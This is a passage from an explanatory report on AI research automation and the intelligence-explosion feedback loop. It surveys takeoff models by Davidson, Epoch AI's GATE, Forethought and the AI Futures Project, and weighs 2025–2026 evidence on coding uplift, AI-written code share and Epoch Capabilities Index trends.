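Cunningham and colleagues also cite a more optimistic paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which argues that most past progress made each piece of data more useful. If so, better algorithms would relieve a data shortage. Figures for the companies' spending on data could help settle the question, but there are hardly any estimates.

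### Training time and delays

Some research steps take just as long no matter how many researchers are available. A company has to finish training a model before using it, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

Suppose each round of a company's research takes six months, three for thinking and coding and three for training the next model. If AI made the thinking and coding instantaneous, a round would still take three months, so the company could complete at most twice as many rounds a year.

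On a fixed number of chips, a shorter training run uses less compute. Cutting a four-month run to one month leaves a quarter of the compute, so software has to become four times as efficient to produce an equally capable model. A company can use a gain in efficiency to train faster or to train a better model, but it can't use the whole gain for both.

Chan and colleagues' calculations of full automation don't account for the time needed to train new models. In those calculations, the ninth doubling of the software level takes about half a month. Progress can't reach that speed if a doubling requires a new model that takes months to train. Ord's minimum generation time rules out infinitely fast growth in such mathematical models for the same reason.

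Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how much a delay slows the feedback. His model has a reproduction number R, which is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Only improvements that survive testing, training and deployment count towards the feedback. If R is above 1, the effect of a small extra improvement grows from one round to the next, and if R is below 1, it fades. The delay between rounds (τ) doesn't change this threshold, but it limits how fast the effect can grow. However fast research becomes, the yearly growth rate of the effect can't exceed

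ln R ÷ τ

The next table uses Burtsev's equation with R = 2 and a six-month delay. At the starting pace of research, the effect would grow 100% a year if there were no delay.

| Pace of research | Yearly growth of the effect without delay | With a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 53% |
| 10 | 1,000% | 117% |
| 100 | 10,000% | 136% |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 139% |

At a growth rate of 139%, the effect doubles every six months, or once per round. The first tenfold increase in the pace of research still more than doubles the growth rate, but the next tenfold increase adds very little. Halving the delay to three months would double the limit. With an R of 1.2 and a six-month delay, the effect would take at least 1.9 years to double, even with unlimited researchers.

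Burtsev assumed the six-month delay as a plausible value rather than measuring it. His other scenarios use about four months for laboratories with short internal cycles and a year for improvements that have to spread between competing blocs of countries. The formula also describes small improvements around an existing path of progress, so it doesn't put an upper limit on total growth. Feedback that gets stronger as AI improves would raise both R and the limit that depends on it.

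The delay also differs between kinds of improvement. A new network design helps only after the company has trained a model with it. A program that makes an existing model run faster needs no new training run, so the company can run more AI researchers almost immediately. Running efficiency could therefore improve several times between two generations of models, while the AI researchers' ability depends mostly on the slower training cycle.

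## What simulations and forecasts of the whole loop predict

Automation, returns to research, chip supply and training time all affect one another, so forecasters use simulations to estimate how fast the whole loop would run. They choose a value for each link, then calculate changes over small time steps, starting each step from the result of the last. The best-known simulations use similar equations, and their results differ mainly because they start at different points and hold different things constant.

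### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson built this model in 2023 to estimate how long it would take to go from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. Each time step of the simulation follows the same order.

1. Multiply software, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. Use that figure to find the share of tasks that AI can do, and check that there is enough compute to run it.
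3. Divide the world's workers, capital and effective compute between software research, chip research and ordinary production.
4. Calculate the output of each with a CES function.
5. Update software, FLOP per dollar and world output, which affects spending on the next training run.

Investment follows a fixed rule. Once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, investors recognize its potential. The largest training run's share of the world's chips then roughly triples every year until it reaches a cap, and the share of compute used to run AI software researchers quickly rises to about 20%.

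Davidson reached his estimate in stages, and comparing them shows how much the feedback from automation contributes.

| Version of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 |
| Full simulation, no help from AI | 12 |
| Full simulation with AI automation | 5 |
| Median of simulations with random inputs | 3 |

In the simple calculation, effective compute has to grow 10,000-fold, or four factors of ten. Using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run quickly provides the first factor of ten. The other three take about eight years at 0.4 factors of ten a year. In the full simulation, which adds further bottlenecks, letting AI help with the work makes the transition about 2.5 times as fast.

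For the last row, Davidson ran a Monte Carlo simulation 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. He redrew any set of inputs implying that the AI of 2023 could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This lowered the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. The median transition took 2.9 years, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.8 and 12.5 years. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years, presumably from a different set of runs.

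For research tasks alone, the median is longer, at 4.3 years. Research may be easier to automate than other work, so AI would reach the 20% mark there earlier, while progress is still slow. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, with the median doubling time for software falling from 2.9 years a decade before full automation to 1.2 years two years before and about ten weeks one year before.

Davidson also varied one input at a time to see which most affected the length of the transition. The two most important were the compute needed to train AI that can do every task and the size of the gap between 20% and 100%. Duplicated effort and the returns to software research came next. The strength of the bottleneck from human tasks ranked sixth.

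The top two inputs are guesses. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 10^36 FLOP to about 10^31, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033, and the transition shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap makes the transition longer but also makes it end earlier, because AI starts helping with research sooner.

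The model leaves out data, delays in putting AI to use and sudden jumps in ability. To allow for these, Davidson widened his range but kept medians of 3 years for the whole economy and 5 for research tasks. His dates are outdated because he assumed that software would take 2.5 years to double, while later estimates for language models give a doubling time of months. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), updating the inputs moves the median for full automation to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

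### GATE and the choice of how much to invest

In *GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 model, investment responds to what AI can earn. An imaginary planner tries to maximise the value of people's consumption over time by dividing the economy's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and data centres, and research on hardware and software.

The feedback runs mainly through the economy. Investment produces effective compute, which automates tasks. Automation raises output, and the planner invests part of the increase in more compute and research. This loop resembles the revenue loop of Cunningham and colleagues, but it involves the whole economy instead of a single company.

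Adjustment costs slow the loop down by making fast construction more expensive than slow construction. If the extra cost rose with the square of the building rate, building four years' worth of data centres in one year would incur four times the extra cost in total. The planner therefore spreads construction out even when more compute would be very profitable. *GATE* also allows for limits on energy and for the heat that computation releases into the environment.

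Users can choose between two extreme assumptions: workers whose tasks AI takes over either move smoothly to the remaining human tasks or leave the workforce for good. If they leave, each remaining task gets no more human effort than before, so automation loses one of its two benefits.

In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much automation each amount of compute will bring, which favours heavy investment before AI has proved valuable. In one of two optional settings, investors are unsure what compute will achieve and learn from results, which should make investment more moderate. In the other, they ignore some of the benefits their research brings to everyone else.

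*GATE* leaves out data, new tasks and the possibility that some algorithms work better at larger scale. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that, under its median settings, AI capable of all cognitive work arrives in 2034, about a decade earlier than Davidson's original median. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to how they treat investment.

### Forethought's model of what follows full automation

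Forethought's 2025 simulation, by Davidson and Houlden, starts when AI has just taken over all AI research. It replaces every researcher at a company with 30 AI systems of equal ability that each think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. It holds physical compute constant from then on, a cautious assumption because companies would probably keep adding chips.

The first input is the immediate jump in the speed of software progress. Forethought compared several ways of estimating it.

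| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Asking five AI researchers for the total | 10 |
| Asking the same researchers about each source of speed-up | 28 |
| Asking researchers how much less compute would slow them down | 21 |
| Cobb-Douglas formula | 15 |

The last figure comes from giving labour and experiment compute an exponent of one half each. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Forethought chose a range of 2 to 32. Its median of 8 is below all four estimates, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier discoveries.

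After the jump, each doubling of software takes

2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Forethought's range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, gives about a 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating at first. Its value of r then falls as software approaches its limit, so the acceleration always ends.

Forethought expresses its results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. It assumes that software contributes half of that progress, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. The step from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT took about three years.

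| Progress from software alone | Chance of it within one year | Chance of it within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The one-year results depend mostly on the initial jump in the speed of software progress. If progress then stayed at that speed, fitting three years of progress into one would require a jump of at least 6x, and fitting in ten would require at least 20x. Under Forethought's distribution for the jump, the chances are 60% and 17%, almost the same as in the full simulation. Over a year, the runs that speed up and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out.

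Acceleration matters more over short periods. Making three years of progress in four months would take a constant 18-fold speed-up. The simulation produces that much progress about 40% of the time, but the initial jump alone is large enough only 21% of the time. At the median r of 1.2, however, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, so ten doublings would raise the speed by only about 40% even if r didn't fall.

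Anyone who doubts the eightfold jump therefore has good reason to doubt the headline result, whatever they think about r. The jump depends on the opinions of a handful of researchers and on the assumption that σ is 1 for labour and experiment compute. If σ had the manufacturing value instead, the sixfold ceiling would rule out an eightfold jump.

The simulation also assumes that nobody pauses to check safety or legal risks. Forethought tried two variants, one in which companies use part of each software gain to shorten training runs and one in which AI takes over research gradually. Neither changed the overall picture. Thirty years of progress in one year would require either a major change in how AI works or software gains of about 30 orders of magnitude.

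### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. Its current model covers the years both before and after full automation. It treats coding and research taste as separate skills, while other models combine them.

The model turns automation into research speed in five steps.

1. The effective compute of the best AI determines the share of coding tasks it can do, along an S-shaped curve.
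2. A CES function combines human and AI coding across tasks, with a low σ of about 0.33. Because of duplicated effort, total coding labour counts only as its square root.
3. Another CES function, with a σ of about 0.87, combines coding labour with experiment compute to give the rate at which the company completes experiments.
4. Research effort is this rate multiplied by research taste, which measures how much each experiment is worth.
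5. Research effort improves software, with each gain harder than the last, and better software raises effective compute.

Suppose AI multiplies coding labour by 100 while experiment compute stays the same. The square root reduces this to 10. If coding and experiment compute matter equally at the start, the company then completes experiments only about 2.9 times as fast. Better research taste that doubled the value of each experiment would double research effort, to 5.7 times the original level. Taste therefore matters more as coding becomes plentiful.

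In the model, the median human researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher in the top 0.1% has about 3.7. AI replaces only the people whose taste it exceeds, so average taste rises slowly at first. Once AI does all the research, progress can accelerate through taste alone if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With a β of 0.5, for example, a doubling of software would have to raise taste by more than 41%. Under Lifland's settings in the first version, the chance of acceleration through taste alone was 38%.

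*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also gives Lifland's forecasts from December 2025. His median date for an "automated coder", AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, was late 2030. The chance of going from there to superintelligence was 26% within one year and 43% within three. By superintelligence he means AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. He adjusted the median date for an automated coder to mid-2032 because the model might contain mistakes and leaves out data shortages. He also raised the three-year chance to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

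The date depended heavily on METR's time horizon, which the project extrapolated to the length of task that an automated coder could handle. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects in particular to the parameter that controls whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier. Changing it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model treats coding and taste as a single skill, and predicts when automation arrives but not how fast progress would be afterwards.

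### The updates of 2026

The AI Futures Project responded to this weakness in August with its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which it prefers, based on coding uplift. In the simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put uplift at 2 in August, with uplift minus 1 doubling every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

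The next table shows how the answer changes with the starting uplift and the doubling time. Kokotajlo regards a starting uplift of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. The value of 4 is the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate the uplift.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Months to an uplift of 20, doubling every 5 months | Months if doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | 31 |
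| 2 | 21 | 15 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 |

The answers range from May 2027 to spring 2030. That is much narrower than METR's range of 2028 to 2049, although the two come from different kinds of test. The method still assumes a smooth trend from the easiest coding tasks to the hardest. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster on the update, suggests that untrustworthy AI could become the bottleneck and slow the trend.

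Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him about the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the project acknowledges that existing views may have influenced such choices. The project also compared events with *AI 2027* and found that progress was running at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

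The August version also simulates the training of the leading AI model, so better algorithms improve AI only after a company trains a new model. In earlier versions, they improved AI immediately. This change made very fast transitions less likely. Halstead thinks the simulation may still leave out other sequential steps, so he set a minimum transition time of six months in a quarter of his simulations.

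In November, the AI Futures Project published another update. According to its title, the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all".

### Where the models differ

| Model | Tasks | Experiments | Physical compute | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | AI takes over more tasks as effective compute grows | Limited compute can hold back software research | Grows with spending and chip research | New chips take time to reach production, but companies use new AI immediately |
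| *GATE* | AI gradually takes over a fixed set of tasks | Not separate from research investment | Planner decides how much to build | Fast construction costs more |
| Forethought | AI does all research from the start | Constant compute, with σ = 1 | Fixed | None, except in the variant with retraining |
| AI Futures Project | Separates coding from research taste | Combined with coding, with σ of about 0.87 | Follows a forecast | Training time since August 2026 |

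Agreement between the four models is not independent confirmation, because Davidson worked on two of them and all four use some version of the same growth law. None of them has been tested against a full transition.

Davidson's three years cover the move to full automation, while Forethought's results describe what happens afterwards. To compare its results with *AI 2027*, Forethought roughly converted that forecast into its own units. Its simulation gives about a 20% chance of progress faster than the scenario's median.

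Pauses like those at OpenAI in 2026 would make progress slower than forecast. The AI Futures Project now says its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Forethought's simulation makes a similar assumption, so neither gives the probability of what will happen.

A pilot survey that METR ran in 2025 comes closer to an unconditional forecast. METR asked AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, for the chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

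Forethought's 60% applies only once AI has automated all AI research, so it isn't directly comparable to these much lower numbers. If a tripling requires full automation and then happens 60% of the time, the experts' answer implies about a one in three chance of full automation by 2029, and the superforecasters' answer about one in eight. The forecasters could therefore accept Forethought's account of what follows full automation and still doubt that such automation will come so soon.

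## How strong the loop was in 2025 and 2026

Every forecast of the loop depends on how much AI already speeds up research. Anthropic and OpenAI published internal figures in 2026 that reduce the uncertainty about this. By their estimates, the amount of research work done by AI has risen steeply, but the pace of AI model improvement has changed much less.

### How much of the work AI does

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

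The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the automated share of research tasks (f), because f weights tasks by pay. In the research group from the earlier example, coding made up 40% of the payroll, so if AI took over 80% of the coding, f would be only 32%.

The 80% may also overstate how much coding has passed from people to AI. If an engineer writes as much code as in 2024 and Claude adds four times as much, Claude's share is 80%, although the engineer has handed over no work. Anthropic's figures are close to this case. If total output has grown eightfold and people write a fifth of it, they write 1.6 times as much code as in 2024. The true number is lower because Claude's share is above 80%. Individuals also differ widely, and one employee had written no code for about five months. Even so, much of Claude's code seems to be code that people would not have written themselves.

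Extra code is often worth less than the code people already wrote. According to a guess in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Some of the extra work is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic lists this as work that would not have happened without Claude, so the company presumably didn't think it was worth four years of an engineer's time.

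The share of research and development that Claude "leads" is closer to f. Chan and colleagues cite it as having reached 26% in August. The measure covers much more than code, but Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role. If the models always overrate that role by the same proportion, the 26% is too high but the rise is real. If newer models overrate it more than older ones, part of the rise is not real.

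A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to any measure of the "fraction of work done by AIs", because AI changes which work a company does. A company that starts many small projects only because AI can handle them will report a higher AI share, even if people still do everything they did before. Weighting each type of task by its share of the work in a fixed base year avoids this problem, but no company has published a figure calculated this way.

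In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the newsletter Latent Space, Jakub Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra to be the intern he wanted. OpenAI both set this goal and judged whether it had met it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. By Davidson's standard, a task that needs this much help isn't yet automated.

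In the most recent outside test, however, none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI ran the test in November, giving the models, which included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. Epoch AI studies AI and doesn't build it, so its tasks differ from those at an AI company, but the result is a reason to doubt that these models could replace researchers outright.

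### Results on well-defined research problems

AI's gains are largest when someone else sets the goal and a computer can check the result. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

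This doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its commercial models 52 times as efficiently, because its engineers have presumably already made most of the easy improvements to the code for those models.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave AI agents more freedom and asked them to find out how a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A result of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of commercial size, which is a serious limitation for research meant to improve those models.

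Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a direction that led the work off course. It showed Claude the session up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whose choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so 51% doesn't mean that Claude's judgement was as good as theirs, and the improvement between the two models is more informative than either figure.

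Progress on tasks that computers can check continued in the autumn. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that about 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can verify. An earlier research version of Claude took 11 days, almost nine times as long. The comparison does not show how much of the speedup came from better software and how much from using more compute.

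### How much faster people work

Estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies people's output, range from below 1 to 4. The table also shows the growth in code per engineer for comparison.

| Source | AI tools | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR trial | Early 2025 | Below 1 | Controlled trial with experienced open-source developers |
| METR survey | Early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 | Technical workers' own estimates |
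| Anthropic poll | Mythos Preview, March 2026 | About 4 | Estimates by 130 members of its research teams |
| Anthropic code count | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 | Code per engineer, compared with 2024 |

Cunningham and colleagues brought the first two results into this debate. They find the size of the self-reported gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. The trial, which found that AI slowed the developers down, is the only one of the four that compared people working with and without AI. It is also the oldest, and its developers used tools from before agents could work alone for hours, so it can't establish how useful the tools of 2026 are. It does show that a capable AI tool can make skilled people slower, which a survey of impressions could easily miss.

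To avoid one source of exaggeration, Anthropic asked its staff how much more they produced on projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes work they took on only because AI made it easy. It still expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below 4, and it thinks the eightfold growth in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Even an accurate uplift figure doesn't measure how much research speeds up, because progress also depends on experiments, training runs and added chips. Anthropic has estimated that overall AI progress would be twice as fast only if uplift were about 40x, roughly ten times what it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that progress would be twice as fast if AI help were equivalent to every researcher working about 5 times as fast. Redwood understands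 the AI Futures Project's model to put that figure at around 8 times.

These three views have quite different implications for the present. The next table assumes that the speed of progress equals uplift raised to a power, chosen so that the speed doubles at the stated uplift.

| Uplift needed to double progress | Speed of progress at an uplift of 2 | Speed of progress at an uplift of 4 |
|---|---|---|
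| 5 | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 1.26 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 1.14 | 1.3 |

If the staff's estimate of an uplift of 4 and Redwood Research's guess were both right, Anthropic would already be progressing 80% faster than it could without AI. Redwood Research doubts the staff's estimate and says it would expect powerful AI much sooner if that estimate were true. With an uplift of 2, all three views imply a speed-up of about a third or less, which would be easy to miss.

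### Whether AI models improve faster

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the broadest measure of how fast AI models improve. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, giving more weight to the benchmarks that best distinguish the models. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A rise of 10 points should represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

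The best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Neither change is good evidence of the feedback loop, because both came before Claude Code, when AI wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI notes that the changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

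Growth has been steady since then. According to an Epoch AI data insight from September 2026, it has been about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

Steady growth in points means exponential growth in effective compute. Across models, ten times as much training compute goes with a score about 15 points higher. A gain of 15 points a year therefore means that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, close to the twelvefold growth in the illustration at the start. If the loop were raising this growth rate, the score would gain more points each year than the year before.

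AI may be contributing even though the line is straight. Because ideas get harder to find, the line might have bent downwards without AI's help. A recent speed-up also might not be visible yet. Suppose software improves threefold a year and added compute supplies the rest of the tenfold growth. If software progress suddenly became twice as fast, the ECI would rise by about 22 points a year instead of 15. After six months, the best model would score 3.6 points more than it otherwise would have. The uncertainty in a single model's score is about as large. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, runs from 151.5 to 158.4. Most software gains also can't affect scores until companies train a new model.

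*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, suggests using it to look for the kind of rapid acceleration that automated research might cause. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes a possible case from April 2026, when Mythos Preview broke the trend in the ECI scores that Anthropic calculates for its own models. The size of the break depends on where the new trend starts.

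| Start of the new trend | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points | 28.8 points | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points | 67.4 points | 4.28 |

Anthropic's graph shows a jump of about 8 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, compared with the 2.6 points the old trend would have produced. The simplest explanation for the other 5.4 points is a larger training run, since 2.3 times as much compute would be enough to produce them. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also gives this as a possible explanation, because leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belongs to a new class of larger models. If a larger run was the cause, growth should fall back towards the old pace once compute returns to its trend.

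The jump may also be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic may work harder on the benchmarks it uses internally. The writer Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive result. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* did not verify his analysis and found a possible error in it, because the score it uses for an older Claude model doesn't match the public one. Naam's conversion is weak evidence by itself, but Epoch AI's own scores grew steadily up to September, which supports his conclusion.

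Any future acceleration will be harder to interpret because hardware for running agents is improving quickly too. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the same chips grew only 2.6-fold. The capacity estimate accounts for memory and communication between chips, which limit how fast agents run. AI companies can therefore run many more AI researchers even if their software doesn't improve, which would speed up research without the software loop.

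### From uplift to the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine uplift and the ECI into a rough estimate of whether growth can accelerate by itself. They use their three-factor condition, which in ECI points is:

return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of software growth > 1

They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so a one-point rise in the ECI raises the log of capability by one. The elasticities in their condition are then gains per ECI point.

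The first factor is r, which they put at about 1. The third comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. A rise of one unit in the natural logarithm of compute, which means 2.7 times as much compute, goes with a rise of about 6.5 points. They assume that better software has the same effect as more compute. The condition becomes

1 × rise in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

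so each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching from one to the other made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual rise, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If uplift rose from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, the rise per point was

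ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9%

The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, a little over half the value needed for self-sustaining acceleration. By the closed-loop formula, a loop this strong would still eventually make software grow 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or 2.3, times as fast as added people and chips could alone.

The next table repeats the calculation with other values. The returns are 0.83 for computer chess, 1 from Cunningham and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Growth accelerates by itself where the loop's strength is above 1.

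| Uplift over 16 ECI points | r = 0.83 | r = 1 | r = 1.26 | r = 1.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.60 |
| Uplift needed | 19 | 12 | 7 | 3.7 |

With the uplift from METR's survey, the loop is too weak at every value of r in the table. With Anthropic's uplift of 4, the conclusion depends on r, and the highest estimate puts the loop just above the threshold. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 covers labour alone and may be too high for this purpose.

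### How far the estimate can be trusted

The calculation overstates the strength of the loop because it treats an uplift of 4 as a fourfold rise in research effort. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, labour is only one input to research. If labour and experiment compute each have an exponent of one half, making researchers four times as productive only doubles research effort. The strength of the loop then falls from 0.56 to 0.28.

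An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Suppose uplift was only 1.4 after the first 10 points and then rose to 4 over the last 6. The recent gain would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold even with an r of 1. If uplift instead rose from 1.2 to 2 over the last 6 points, the recent gain would be 9% per point. So the loop could have passed the threshold recently, but only if uplift is high today and rose steeply over the last few points.

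The starting value matters less. If AI tools made engineers 20% slower in early 2025, uplift has since risen fivefold instead of fourfold, and the average gain per point is 10%.

Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift with Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. A different gap for Mythos Preview would change the 9%, but an uplift of 4 would reach the threshold only if the gap were as small as 9 points. Epoch AI also switched the index to a new statistical method in November, so the scores behind the calculation may have shifted.

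The 6.5-point figure could be wrong in a more fundamental way, because it measures the effect of more compute. Better software on fixed compute may have a smaller effect if some algorithms help only in large training runs. If that effect is 4 points, the threshold rises from 15% to 25% per ECI point.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the gain in research effort, based on spending:

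rise in research effort per ECI point = value of one ECI point in AI researchers × share of research spending on running AI researchers

At an exchange rate derived from two older studies, each ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more AI researchers. For the gain per point to reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers. At the low end of the range, even the whole budget would fall just short. If the company spent 10% of its budget this way, the gain would be only 1.5% to 3% per point.

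That is far below the 9% from Anthropic's poll. The poll's figure may be too high, or the older studies may undervalue better models. Companies also may not have adjusted their spending yet to tools that improve this quickly, in which case the spending share understates how much AI contributes. The rapid growth in OpenAI's spending on internal coding agents fits this last explanation. Both methods put the loop below the threshold when r is 1, but their estimates of how far below differ by a factor of three to six.

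### Whether the loop is getting stronger

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't currently strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be getting stronger. They expect the gain per ECI point to keep rising, because improvements in models have so far helped research more and more. For example, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues also think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

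How soon the loop might reach the threshold depends on how fast uplift grows. At 15 ECI points a year, a gain of 15% per point means that AI has to make research effort grow tenfold every year. Kokotajlo's trend from the previous section starts at an uplift of 2 and reaches 6.3 after one year and 29 after two. That is 3.1-fold growth in the first year and 4.6-fold in the second, and growth on this trend can never exceed 5.3-fold a year. This is always less than tenfold, so with an r of 1 the loop would stay below the threshold even as uplift rose to very high levels. With an r of 1.89, uplift has to grow only 3.4-fold a year, and the loop would pass the threshold in the second year.

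This test may overstate the loop's strength, because Kokotajlo's figures are for coding and other research work may speed up less. It also assumes that ECI growth stays at 15 points a year. But it shows that AI could make researchers 20 times as productive at coding without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration.

Anthropic is more confident that progress will compound. It argues that most AI progress comes from routine work, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If Claude did all of this work and people only set directions, each person could direct far more research than before, even if Claude never developed good judgement. Anthropic considers it unlikely that current trends will stall, because every capability it can measure has kept improving. Its co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end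 of 2028.

Anthropic's argument supports a large gain from automation, but not necessarily a growing one, because the people who set directions would still limit the pace of research. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it. It has started to automate review too, with an AI reviewer that reads every proposed change. A retrospective test found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's website but missed the rest, which is a reason to keep people involved.

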